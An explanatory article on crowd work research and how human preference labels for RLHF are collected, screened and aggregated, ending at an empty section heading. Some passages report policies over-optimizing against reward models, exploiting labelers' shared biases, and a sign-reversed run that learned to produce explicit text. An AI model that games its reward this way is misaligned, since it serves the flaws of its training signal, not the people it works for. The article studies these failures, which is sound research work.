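# Crowd work research and the collection of human feedback for AI

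## Crowd work research and how human feedback is collected

Crowd work is paid work that people do online as part of a distributed, changing workforce. It often consists of small tasks, such as naming the objects in a photograph, transcribing a minute of speech, or deciding whether two catalog entries describe the same product. The person or organization that posts and pays for the work is the requester, and anyone who does it is a worker. From about 2008, researchers in computing and the social sciences studied how requesters could get reliable judgments from people they would never meet, and how the workers fared.

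Developers of AI language models later needed judgments of much the same kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's choices between its outputs, often tens of thousands of them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early project at the AI company Anthropic. About 80 percent of the project's data came from a marketplace that crowd work researchers had been studying for more than a decade.

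### How a task on Mechanical Turk worked

The marketplace, Amazon Mechanical Turk, opened in 2005 and, according to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), shut permanently on September 30, 2026. Requesters split their projects into self-contained tasks. In an example from Amazon's documentation, a requester with 10,000 images to sort created 10,000 separate tasks, which hundreds of workers could take up at the same time. For each task, the requester set a reward, a time limit and the number of workers who would answer it. Requesters could compare several answers to the same task to check quality or to see how opinions differed. They could also restrict a task to workers with qualifications such as a place of residence or a good record on the requester's earlier tasks.

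Workers saw a list of tasks, each with a description, a reward and a time limit. They could preview a task before accepting it, and Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip tasks that paid too little for the effort. Accepting a task started a timer. If the time ran out, the task went back on the list for other workers.

Once the worker had submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. If the requester did nothing, the system approved it automatically. The worker was paid only if the answer was approved. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, requesters rejected an answer when they believed that it was wrong, that the worker had not completed the task correctly, or that the worker had not followed the instructions. Amazon took no part in the decision. A worker who objected could write to the requester, who might not read the message. Requesters could also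 pay a bonus for good work and, according to Amazon's developer guide, block a worker from their future tasks.

In this cycle, requesters had to decide whether to pay for each answer without knowing the right one, since they would not have needed workers if they had known it. Much of the research that followed was about how to make that decision.

### The research field and its map

Three conferences published much of this research. CHI, the Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, has run since 1982 and is the leading venue for research on how people use computers. CSCW, the Conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, covers technologies that affect groups, organizations, communities and networks, according to the organizers of its 29th conference (2026). HCOMP, the Conference on Human Computation and Crowdsourcing, is narrower and first met in November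 2013. Hartman and Horvitz, in the *Preface* to its first proceedings, described it as a venue for work on systems in which a program calls on people to do part of a computation.

In *The Future of Crowd Work* (CSCW 2013), Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues sorted the field's problems into twelve areas. They began by asking whether they could foresee a crowd workplace where they would want their own children to work, and they worried that the field would settle for cheap piecework. They covered only paid online work, which excluded volunteers such as Wikipedia's editors.

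| Group | Area | The problem |
|---|---|---|
| Work process | Workflow | Splitting a large job into parts and joining the results |
| | Task assignment | Whether workers choose tasks or the platform hands them out |
| | Hierarchy | Whether workers can manage and review other workers |
| | Real-time work | Gathering a crowd within seconds of a request |
| | Synchronous collaboration | Getting strangers to work together at the same moment |
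| | Quality control | Preventing poor answers, or finding them afterwards |
| Computation | Crowds guiding AIs | Using people's answers to train and supervise software |
| | AIs guiding crowds | Using software to direct and teach workers |
| | Platforms | How a marketplace's design shapes dealings between the two sides |
| Workers | Job design | Making tasks varied and meaningful enough to do well |
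| | Reputation and credentials | How each side can tell whom to trust |
| | Motivation and rewards | What makes people work carefully, money included |

Quality control had received the most attention by then. Kittur and colleagues cited estimates that 30 percent or more of Mechanical Turk submissions might be low quality, and they divided the remedies into designing tasks so that poor work is hard to submit and filtering answers after they arrive. Requesters can filter with gold questions (tasks with a known answer, mixed in to test a worker) or by giving more weight to workers who agree with others. These filters fail on some tasks, such as essays, which have no known answer to test against. Workers can also defeat them by coordinating their replies, and one worker told Kittur and colleagues that people colluded on wrong answers "to trick the system."

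Kittur and colleagues called it a myth that poor work usually came from lazy or dishonest workers. They had seen many cases where the task was at fault. Instructions left out borderline cases, interfaces had bugs, and gold questions were more subjective than the requester realized, so careful workers lost pay for defensible answers. These rejections also lowered a worker's approval percentage, which made up most of their record on Mechanical Turk, so the harm went beyond losing a few cents. The evidence was the researchers' own experience as requesters and a survey of 104 workers, half in the United States and half in India, of whom they kept 100. All had more than 500 approved tasks, so the system had worked tolerably well for them, and they had some reason to blame requesters for bad results. The survey makes it credible that bad tasks were common, but it doesn't show what share of bad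 answers they caused.

Of the twelve areas, "crowds guiding AIs" leads most directly to RLHF. It appealed least to the workers, perhaps with good reason, Kittur and colleagues remarked, since workers may end up training machines to replace them. They proposed that developers model the biases and intuitions people bring to their answers rather than treat those answers as ground truth. They wrote this in 2013 as a suggestion for a research program, but it now reads like advice to anyone who trains a model on human preferences.

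Crowd work research had shifted to other topics by the time training on human feedback became common. Oppenlaender, Gadiraju and Hosio (2025), in *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?*, reviewed all 250 papers that HCOMP published from 2013 to 2024. Early papers focused on quality control, task design, incentives and ways of combining labels. From 2018, papers gradually shifted toward explainable AI, fairness and decisions that people and AI systems make together, and by 2023 the words "crowd" and "worker" no longer appeared as a pair in titles and abstracts. HCOMP is one conference with about twenty papers a year, and its researchers may have published crowd work studies elsewhere. Still, the timing was unfortunate, because the shift was already under way when the best-known early RLHF projects appeared, from 2020 to 2022.

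### From a choice to a trained model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used RLHF to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Bai and colleagues applied the procedure to open-ended conversation.

1. Somebody supplies a prompt. For the summaries it was a Reddit post; in the conversation project, workers typed their own requests to the model.
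2. One or more models produce two or more outputs for that prompt. Stiennon and colleagues also put summaries by the posts' human authors into the comparisons.
3. A labeler, meaning a worker who judges or compares the outputs of an AI model, picks the better one. The resulting records of which output won make up the preference data.
4. The developer trains a reward model on these records. It is usually a copy of a language model with a new final layer, so that it takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score.
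5. The developer trains the language model itself, which in this role has the name "policy." The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

The developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs and repeat the process. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week during the last phase of their project.

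Step 3 discards a good deal of information. The workers in the conversation project marked how strongly they preferred one response, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest as wins of equal weight. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that other projects make the same reduction. He adds that the winning output only has to be better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

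The link between a choice and a score is a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A chosen) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here A and B are two outputs for the same prompt, r_A and r_B are their scores from the reward model, and P(A chosen) is the predicted probability that a labeler picks A. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 0.73, and if it scores two points higher, 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

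Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make this quantity small, on average, over all the comparisons in the data:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In this expression, r_chosen is the score of the output that the labeler picked, r_rejected is the score of the other, and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. If the labeler picked A, the loss is 0.31; if the labeler picked B, it is 1.31. The strength of the push on the score gap equals the probability that the model had given to the output the labeler did not pick, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. A label that contradicts the current scores therefore pushes on them nearly three times as hard here as one that confirms them, and this is true whether the label came from an expert or from someone who clicked at random.

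The same formula determines how disagreement among labelers affects a reward model's scores. If 60 percent of labelers prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals 0.6, which puts A about 0.4 points ahead. This small gap is the same whether the outputs are nearly equal in quality, the labelers were careless, or two groups of labelers hold firm and opposite views.

Bai and colleagues checked the formula against choices held out of training. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted with good accuracy how often workers would prefer one response to another, and a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The scores therefore track the labelers' choices, but this check doesn't show whether those choices were good.

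For step 5, Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy this reward for writing output y in response to prompt x:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy produces y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the policy becomes more likely to produce outputs that the starting model rarely would. It is included because the reward model was trained on a limited range of outputs, and its scores outside that range are unreliable.

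Developers now buy much of their preference data from vendors that recruit and manage labelers. Lambert describes a small contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and says the buyer should expect to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. He also observes that, as of 2026, no openly released model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. Outsiders know much less about current practice than about the early projects.

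### Measuring agreement

Crowd work researchers and RLHF developers both judge their labels partly by whether people give the same ones. The agreement rate is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It is easy to compute and easy to overrate, because two people who guess will often coincide. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

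"Observed" is the agreement rate, and "chance" is the rate at which two judges would agree if each answered at random but kept their usual proportion of each answer. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate, and negative for agreement below it. Cohen's kappa is the best-known statistic of this form.

If two labelers compare the same 100 pairs of outputs and pick the same winner in 70, their agreement rate is 0.7. If each picks the output on the left half the time, chance would give an agreement rate of 0.5, and the rate corrected for chance is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both instead tend to pick the left-hand output, and do so 80 percent of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the corrected rate for the same 70 matches falls to 0.06.

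Papers on preference data often report the raw agreement rate. Stiennon and colleagues reported 77 percent between labelers and researchers, and Bai and colleagues reported about 63 percent. Even a rate corrected for chance measures only consistency. Two labelers who both favor whichever answer sounds more confident will agree well beyond chance, and the correction will not reveal their shared bias.

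### When a policy trains against the labels

Researchers trained models on human labels long before RLHF. Oppenlaender and colleagues recount that HCOMP researchers worked on combining crowd answers partly to train computer vision systems. An image classifier trained on flawed labels will repeat the flaws, but it doesn't produce the images it classifies. In RLHF, the policy produces the outputs that the reward model scores, and training makes the highest-scoring ones more frequent, including those that score high by mistake.

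Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of optimizing against a reward model. They trained several policies against the same reward model, each with a different penalty β, and had labelers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and at the most extreme levels, they liked the summaries less as the predicted scores rose.

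Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a policy against one model while tracking its score on the other. The two scores rose together until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores than the other. This test can detect errors specific to one half of the data, but not habits that the labelers shared, since those appear in both halves.

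This distinction between scattered and shared error affects which findings from the older research apply when labels train a reward model that a policy then optimizes against. If 80 percent of labelers prefer output A to output B, and one label in ten then flips at random, A's recorded share falls to 74 percent. A still wins, and with enough data the order of the outputs survives. If the labelers instead share a taste for longer answers, the order itself can change, and the policy will follow it. Gold questions and majority votes are good at removing scattered error but do much less about shared error, and many preference judgments have no gold answer. Other findings, such as the damage that unclear instructions do, seem likely to carry over with little change.

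## Selecting workers and checking their work

Requesters could not check most answers directly, so they looked for indirect evidence about the workers. They tested workers before a job, mixed in questions with known answers, had other workers review the results, and recorded how long people took and where they clicked. Developers who collected preference data reused most of these checks, but the checks suited preference data less well because many of them require at least some questions to have a correct answer.

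### Testing workers before the job

The easiest way to screen workers was by their approval rate, but this was a weak test. *MisinfoEval* (2024), a study of false news in social media feeds, recruited 9,262 American workers on Mechanical Turk, all with an approval rate of at least 98 percent. To qualify, they had to write down how many posts the feed contained and how many they had to interact with. Only 4,950 workers, or 53 percent, passed. One likely reason is that Mechanical Turk approved answers by default, so a high approval rate showed mainly that few requesters had complained.

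A requester learns more from a trial run on the real task. *The Next Chapter* (2023), a study of stories written by language models, had candidates rate six stories, five by various programs and one by a person. Candidates qualified if they gave the human story at least 3.5 on average and gave no more than 2.0 to a story from a trigram model, a crude program that picks each word based on the previous two. The average excluded ratings of "interestingness" because the researchers considered them subjective. The test only required candidates to tell a competent story from near-gibberish, which a careful reader can do even though nobody can say whether a story deserves a 3 or a 4.

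Some tasks have rules that workers must learn first. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which workers argue over their answers to difficult questions. In early trials, many workers hurried through the training, and filtering them by their answers to gold questions did not help because it did not teach them the rules. The researchers switched to a quiz that both trained and selected workers. It introduced a concept, asked a question about it and gave immediate feedback.

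*Cicero* also examined an earlier proposal to select workers whose written justifications were more complex according to a readability formula. After improving the training, the researchers found no significant correlation between this measure and workers' initial accuracy on one of their tasks. Anthropic later selected its labelers partly by how well they wrote.

### Questions with known answers

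Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, tested the effect of requiring workers to answer questions that the requester can verify. They asked workers to rate the quality of 14 Wikipedia articles and compared the ratings with those of Wikipedia administrators. In the first version of the task, 58 workers rated the articles and wrote what each one needed. About 49 percent of the written responses were useless, and the correlation between the workers' average ratings and the administrators' was 0.50. In the second version, 124 workers first had to count an article's references, images and sections and supply keywords that summarized it. The share of useless written responses fell to about 3 percent, and the correlation rose to 0.66.

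With only 14 articles, these two correlations are too close to show a real difference in rating quality. The fall in junk responses is much stronger evidence of an improvement. The counting questions could expose workers who had not opened the article, but they probably also changed what workers did. Someone who has to scroll through an article to count its pictures has already done part of the work of judging it, so making up a rating saves less time.

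A gold question tests a worker on the task itself. An attention check tests only whether the worker is reading, for example by telling them to pick the first option. Both can misfire, as Gadiraju and colleagues (2015) showed in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*. They gave a survey to 1,000 workers on CrowdFlower, another marketplace, and sorted the unreliable ones by what they had done:

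- Ineligible workers took the survey although they did not meet its stated requirements.
- Fast deceivers typed or pasted anything that would get them to the end.
- Rule breakers gave real answers but ignored instructions, such as a request for a certain number of keywords.
- Smart deceivers gave worthless answers that satisfied every rule the software could enforce.
- "Gold standard preys" answered properly and then failed a test question, perhaps because they were tired or bored.

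Gold questions easily catch fast deceivers. Smart deceivers are harder to catch because they look for the test questions and answer those carefully. A requester who discards all work from anyone who misses a test question will also lose some good work.

### Reviewers and behavioral traces

Requesters can also pay workers to review other workers' answers. This suits essays and other work that has no answer key. It is expensive because the reviewer has to read the same material again. The requester also needs some reason to trust the reviewer. Majority voting avoids a separate review by having several people answer the same question.

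Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, used workers' behavior to predict whether their answers would be good. Their software recorded activity on the task page, such as mouse movement, scrolling, typing and pauses, and they trained models on these traces for classification, writing and reading comprehension tasks. The traces alone predicted quality, and models trained on one task carried over to related ones. The method needs no gold answers when it is in use, but training the models requires work that someone has already graded. It also measures effort more directly than judgment, since a labeler can read two responses slowly and still prefer the one with an invented fact.

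### Ziegler et al. and the problem of late detection

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., OpenAI, 2019) used hidden gold questions to check freelancers' work. The vendor, Scale AI, taught the task to a few trusted labelers and had them answer many items. Items on which several of them agreed became gold questions. Scale mixed these into the freelancers' work, estimated each freelancer's reliability, gave them more or fewer tests depending on that estimate, and removed those who did badly.

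Checking labelers' work was hard partly because the task itself was hard. Labelers picked the best of four outputs, so random choices would agree 25 percent of the time. Two researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time, and a researcher and a labeler agreed roughly 40 percent of the time. A labeler who disagreed with the benchmark might therefore be careless or might be judging a close call.

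Ziegler and colleagues made things harder by collecting labels "online," meaning while the policy was training. Their system worked in a loop:

1. The current policy wrote outputs and the system sent them to labelers, keeping at least 1,000 requests outstanding.
2. The labels came back and joined the training data.
3. The system retrained the reward model on everything collected so far, 19 times in the course of a run.
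4. The policy continued to train against the new scores.

Scale could recognize a poor labeler only after they had answered enough benchmark questions. By then, some of their other labels had already gone through steps 2 to 4. Removing the labeler did not undo the training that their errors had already influenced. Ziegler and colleagues report that they often noticed drops in quality only after a training run had finished, sometimes well after. The researchers also failed to notice that the summarization labelers had come to reward copied sentences.

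The hidden tests also became easier to detect. Scale had built them from outputs of the starting model, so at first they looked like the policy's outputs and freelancers could not tell them from real work. As the policy changed, its outputs looked less like the tests, and an observant freelancer could in principle have noticed the difference. Any project that reuses old gold questions on a changing model has this problem.

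In one run, a programming error reversed the reward, so the policy learned to produce whatever labelers would rate worst. The instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the policy soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and found the error after training had ended. The existing checks were designed for the vendor to catch bad labelers, and a labeler who saw that the model had gone wrong could not stop the run. The researchers suggested giving labelers something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the assembly line.

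Ziegler and colleagues concluded that future projects should collect labels in batches. The policy then stays fixed while labelers compare its outputs, and the developer has time to examine the labels before training on them. With or without batches, quality control required extra labeling. The reported label counts excluded answers to test questions and work that Scale had discarded, which together could outnumber the labels used in a short run.

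### Training labelers and keeping in touch with them

Stiennon and colleagues gave labelers work in batches and took over much of the vendor's role. Before writing the instructions, they compared summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labelers. New labelers received paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, the website immediately showed which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The researchers kept labelers who reached a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with them.

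The speed requirement guards against slow work, whereas the usual worry about crowd workers is that they go too fast. Stiennon and colleagues paid by the hour, so slow labelers cost them more money. Mechanical Turk workers were paid by the task, so working slowly lowered their own hourly earnings.

Once labelers had started, 10 to 20 percent of each person's questions came from a pool shared with other labelers. The researchers used the overlap to estimate quality and to show labelers where they disagreed with others. Labelers could discuss hard cases in a chat room, come to office hours, and sometimes talk through disagreements with a researcher by video. The researchers dismissed the weakest performers and kept the good ones for the whole project.

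They also watched for drift, the gradual change in people's standards as they gain experience. Most batches contained comparisons between the same two sources, an early model and the human-written summaries. Because the sources stayed the same, a shift in how often labelers preferred one would have meant that the labelers' standards had changed. This kind of check works without known correct answers, as long as the things being compared are fixed. The labelers' preference stayed roughly constant.

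Agreement was much better with this procedure than in Ziegler and colleagues' work, but it's hard to tell which changes improved it. Stiennon and colleagues changed the instructions, training, vendors and collection schedule together, and did not test each change separately. They also had workers compare two summaries instead of four, which by itself raises the agreement rate.

### Three other ways to choose labelers

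Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a model that follows written requests. The prompts came from customers as well as labelers, and some concerned violence, politics or other sensitive subjects. The researchers therefore wanted labelers who would notice harmful content, and they screened candidates in four ways:

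| Part of the screening | What candidates did | Approximate cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | Flagged text that could cause strong negative feelings | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Ranking | Ordered several model outputs by quality | 75% agreement with researchers |
| Writing | Answered prompts that needed a delicate reply | 6 out of 7, as graded by researchers |
| Self-assessment | Named the topics and cultural groups for which they could identify sensitive speech | None |

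The researchers made the final selection of about 40 people by judgment. The last part was meant to get a team with varied knowledge, because the law did not allow them to hire contractors by demographic group.

Anthropic tested workers much less. Bai and colleagues invited workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. They then reviewed the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who had produced about 80 percent of the data, and put those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied on a list of "select" workers. They did not filter by agreement, because writing was easier to check and they conjectured that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would probably also be good judges of its replies. The *Cicero* result gives some reason to doubt this conjecture, although those workers had already been trained and were doing a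 different task.

Bai and colleagues measured workers' agreement with researchers only afterwards, and described the result, about 63 percent, as poor. They also noticed that workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which the workers could have tested by clicking. The researchers had told workers that "lying isn't helpful," but had not expected them to do much fact-checking. The selection process rewarded good conversation, so it may have favored workers who were good at that rather than at checking facts.

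For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of harmful and harmless answers, researchers used 70 full-time workers managed by a vendor. The vendor's staff checked each batch of labels first. The researchers then checked it again and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90 percent of the labels. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent.

Better workers were only part of the reason. The *BeaverTails* researchers had found that their criteria for calling an answer harmful were too simple, and agreement rose by about 15 percent when they revised them. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) likewise says that low agreement can come from bad guidelines, a subjective task or unsuitable workers, and that the agreement figure alone can't show which. If the *BeaverTails* researchers had responded to 65 percent agreement by replacing workers, they would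 have kept the faulty criteria.

A later project that adopted the harm categories from *BeaverTails* added an entrance exam. Candidates had to match at least 90 percent of the researchers' answer key, and 70 of about 200 passed. The researchers then checked at least a tenth of every batch, again with a 90 percent threshold, and two of them had to approve a rejection. They did not require 100 percent, partly because of the cost and partly because it would have pushed their own biases into the data. Such an audit is useful but not very precise. If the researchers would agree with 85 percent of the labels in a batch and they check 100 of them, the batch still passes about one time in ten.

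### Did the screening help?

Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors without screening them. This group produced no training data and only helped with evaluation. Its members agreed with one another at least as often as the screened labelers did, at 77.3 ± 1.3 percent compared with 72.6 ± 1.5 percent.

The screened and unscreened labelers weren't randomly assigned to their groups and did different work, so the unscreened group may have had easier comparisons. The researchers also used screening mainly to find people who could recognize sensitive content, rather than to increase agreement, and a team chosen for its varied knowledge might reasonably disagree more. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the screening made labels more consistent.

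In Stiennon and colleagues' project, labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65 percent, for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85 percent, for the best on the easiest. Dropping the weakest labelers' data did not improve the reward model. Labels that labelers felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but including them was better than leaving them out.

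This is less surprising given that training tolerates scattered errors, and dropping a labeler who is right 65 percent of the time also removes the correct labels. The researchers had already dismissed their worst performers, so the remaining labelers varied less in quality. The result therefore suggests that stricter filtering by agreement may not be worth the lost data once labelers have passed some minimum standard, but it doesn't show that a project can hire anyone.

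### Gold questions with contestable answers

Suppose a developer gives labelers ten gold questions, each with two options, and requires eight correct answers. Someone who clicks at random has a (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or 5.5 percent, chance of passing. But the test would also reject many honest labelers. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, labelers agreed with researchers about 73 percent of the time. An honest labeler with a 73 percent chance of matching the key on each question would pass only about 47 percent of the time. On one set of summaries, the researchers agreed with each other at the same 73 percent rate, so a researcher tested against a colleague's answers would also have about a 47 percent chance of passing.

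More questions help only if the pass mark takes honest disagreement into account:

| Labeler's chance of matching the key | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 80 of 100 | Passes with 62 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (clicks at random) | 5.5% | under 0.1% | 1% |
| 60% (careful, different taste) | 17% | under 0.1% | 38% |
| 73% (careful, typical) | 47% | 7% | over 99% |
| 85% (careful, same taste as the key's writers) | 82% | 93% | over 99% |

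A pass mark of 80 out of 100 excludes nearly everyone who clicks at random, but also nearly every typical labeler. A pass mark of 62 separates those two groups well. Either mark disadvantages careful labelers with different tastes. A developer who uses contestable questions to test diligence ends up hiring people who share the opinions of whoever wrote the answer key.

Discussion can make an answer key look more reliable. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Some of the increase probably came from correcting mistakes, such as a false statement in a summary that one person had overlooked. Some may have come from the group settling on a convention, such as how much missing detail to forgive. A developer may legitimately want new labelers to learn such a convention, but a labeler who hasn't learned it yet is not necessarily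 careless.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose to use only questions that are hardly contestable. In one version of their model, a worker pays attention to a given item with probability θ and otherwise picks at random. If p is the probability that an attentive worker picks the key's answer, then

P(worker matches the key) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

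If an attentive worker matches the answer key on a question 60 percent of the time, and a worker who clicks at random matches it 50 percent of the time, a single answer is almost no evidence of whether the worker was paying attention. Questions on which the attentive worker matches the key 95 percent of the time are more useful. With ten of these questions and a pass mark of eight, the attentive worker passes 99 percent of the time and the random clicker passes 5.5 percent of the time.

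Liu and colleagues add that gold questions should look like the ordinary ones, so that workers treat them the same way. To find them, they run an existing reward model over the unlabeled comparisons and take those where its predicted probability is farthest from one half. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the model matched the human labels more than 90 percent of the time for the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about. They suggest using a few dozen to a hundred of these questions, with experts making the final selection if possible.

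They also explain why testing people is harder than testing a machine part. A part's quality is fixed, so the uncertainty of a pass-or-fail result shrinks exponentially with the number of tests. When a bonus depends on passing, workers can adjust their effort to stay close to the pass mark and avoid extra work. The variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

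In an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, another marketplace for online workers, Liu and colleagues compared these questions with attention checks such as "Please select the first option." For each kind of check, they compared workers who answered every check correctly with workers who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on the ordinary questions was larger with the new questions. The evidence is modest, and accuracy on the ordinary questions is only a proxy for quality, but the result makes sense because workers can spot an obvious attention check even when skimming the page.

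The proposal is a good way to find people who aren't reading, but it doesn't test how well someone judges close comparisons, where a developer most needs human judgment. The selection method can also repeat earlier labelers' bias. If a reward model learned from labelers who liked long answers, its most confident predictions may be for pairs in which one answer is long, and the "gold" answers would then favor length too. Expert review could catch this if the experts know to look for it.

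### Workers who answer with language models

All of these checks assume that a person produces the answers. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the crowd workers in their study had used a language model for the task. They had 44 workers on Mechanical Turk write short summaries of medical abstracts, recorded keystrokes to see who pasted text, and used a classifier trained to tell human summaries from ones written by ChatGPT. They did not ask workers what they had done, although news reports have called the study a survey.

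The estimate comes from a small group of workers on one marketplace, doing a task that language models already did well. Summarizing also takes much longer than choosing between two responses, so these workers had more to gain from using a model. The share of preference labels that come from machines could therefore be lower than the estimate or, with today's better models, higher.

The practice is harder to detect in preference labeling, because the classifier needed a paragraph of text to examine and a labeler who clicks on "A" writes none. If labelers also write prompts, as Bai and colleagues' workers did, or explain their choices, a developer can look for pasted text. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on the labeler's behavior, such as whether they copied the two responses or kept leaving the page.

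Gold questions offer little protection against labelers who paste both responses into a chatbot and report its choice, because the chatbot will usually do well on comparisons with an obvious answer. Carefully chosen gold questions may offer the least protection. Liu and colleagues' method picks the comparisons that are easiest for a reward model, and these will probably be easy for another language model too. Agreement statistics could even improve, because labelers who consult the same chatbot will tend to give the same answers. They would then also make the same errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

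## Combining several workers' answers

Workers who pass screening still make honest mistakes. A requester can reduce the effect of these mistakes by giving several workers the same question and combining their answers, which researchers call aggregation. Aggregation helps only to the extent that workers make mistakes on different questions.

### Majority votes

The simplest method takes the answer that most workers gave. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how much this helps on questions with two possible answers. If each worker is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the majority of three workers is right with probability

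q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly one can be wrong. The same reasoning extends to larger groups:

| Accuracy of each worker | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |

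Majority voting reduces accuracy if workers are wrong more often than right, as they may be on a trick question. Even when voting helps, it can be an expensive substitute for better workers. Eleven people who are each right 60 percent of the time are less accurate together than one who is right 80 percent of the time. If three workers are right 60, 70 and 80 percent of the time, their majority is right 79 percent of the time, so the requester would do slightly better to use the best worker alone, if they knew who that was.

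*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) tested voting and averaging with real workers. The researchers collected ten answers per item on Mechanical Turk for five language tasks that experts had already labeled. In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed each of six emotions, and whether each headline was positive or negative overall. The researchers then asked how many workers' ratings they had to average to match the experts as closely as a single expert matched the others.

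Matching one expert took four workers on average, but the number varied a lot by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, even ten workers fell short of one expert. The benchmark was also fairly easy, because averaging the workers' ratings partly cancelled their individual quirks, while the expert ratings came from one person. The result shows that a few workers can replace an expert on some tasks, but not that they can replace a panel of experts.

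In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. The majority disagreed with the experts' label in only one passage, by nine votes to one. The workers were right, as the experts had labeled the president of Egypt as the head of a company. A strong majority can therefore reveal errors in an answer key, which helps requesters avoid penalizing workers for correct answers.

Snow and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict the emotion ratings. For five of the seven ratings, a program trained on one worker's rating per headline did better than one trained on a single expert's ratings. They suggested this was because each set of worker ratings came from several people, so no one person's bias affected the whole set. If they are right, a developer who collects one label per item can still benefit from dividing the items among many people. Anthropic's early conversation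 data came mostly from a few prolific workers, so it was less protected against individual bias.

### A second label or a new item

Money spent on labeling the same item again could instead pay for labeling a new one. To compare these options, Sheng and colleagues took 12 standard datasets with known labels, flipped labels at random to simulate workers of a chosen accuracy, and trained decision trees on the results.

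In the first experiments, new items were assumed to be free and only labels cost money. On a dataset about mushrooms, with workers who were right 60 percent of the time, relabeling an initial set of 100 items produced a better model than labeling new ones. With workers who were right 80 percent of the time and an initial set of 50 items, labeling new items worked better. Relabeling can at best match the model that perfect labels on the same items would produce, and with only 50 items that model isn't very good.

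In practice, somebody has to find or prepare each item. When an item cost three times as much as a label and workers were right 60 percent of the time, buying five labels per item gave better models for the same money on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage grew as items became more expensive.

Sheng and colleagues also found that relabeling the items with the most evenly split votes performed worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels. If workers are right 60 percent of the time, a split of 600 votes to 400 is expected, and the majority answer is practically certain. Three matching votes are wrong 23 percent of the time. Under this method, new labels kept going to split items and never to items on which the first few workers had agreed on a wrong answer.

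A better plan concentrated new labels on items where both the label, given the number of votes so far, and the trained models' predictions were uncertain. At 60 percent worker accuracy, it raised average model accuracy from 73.7 percent, with the same number of labels spread evenly, to 79.5 percent. However, the experiments used simulated workers who made independent errors and found every item equally hard. Sheng and colleagues expected real workers to make correlated errors and left that problem open.

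### Estimating reliability without an answer key

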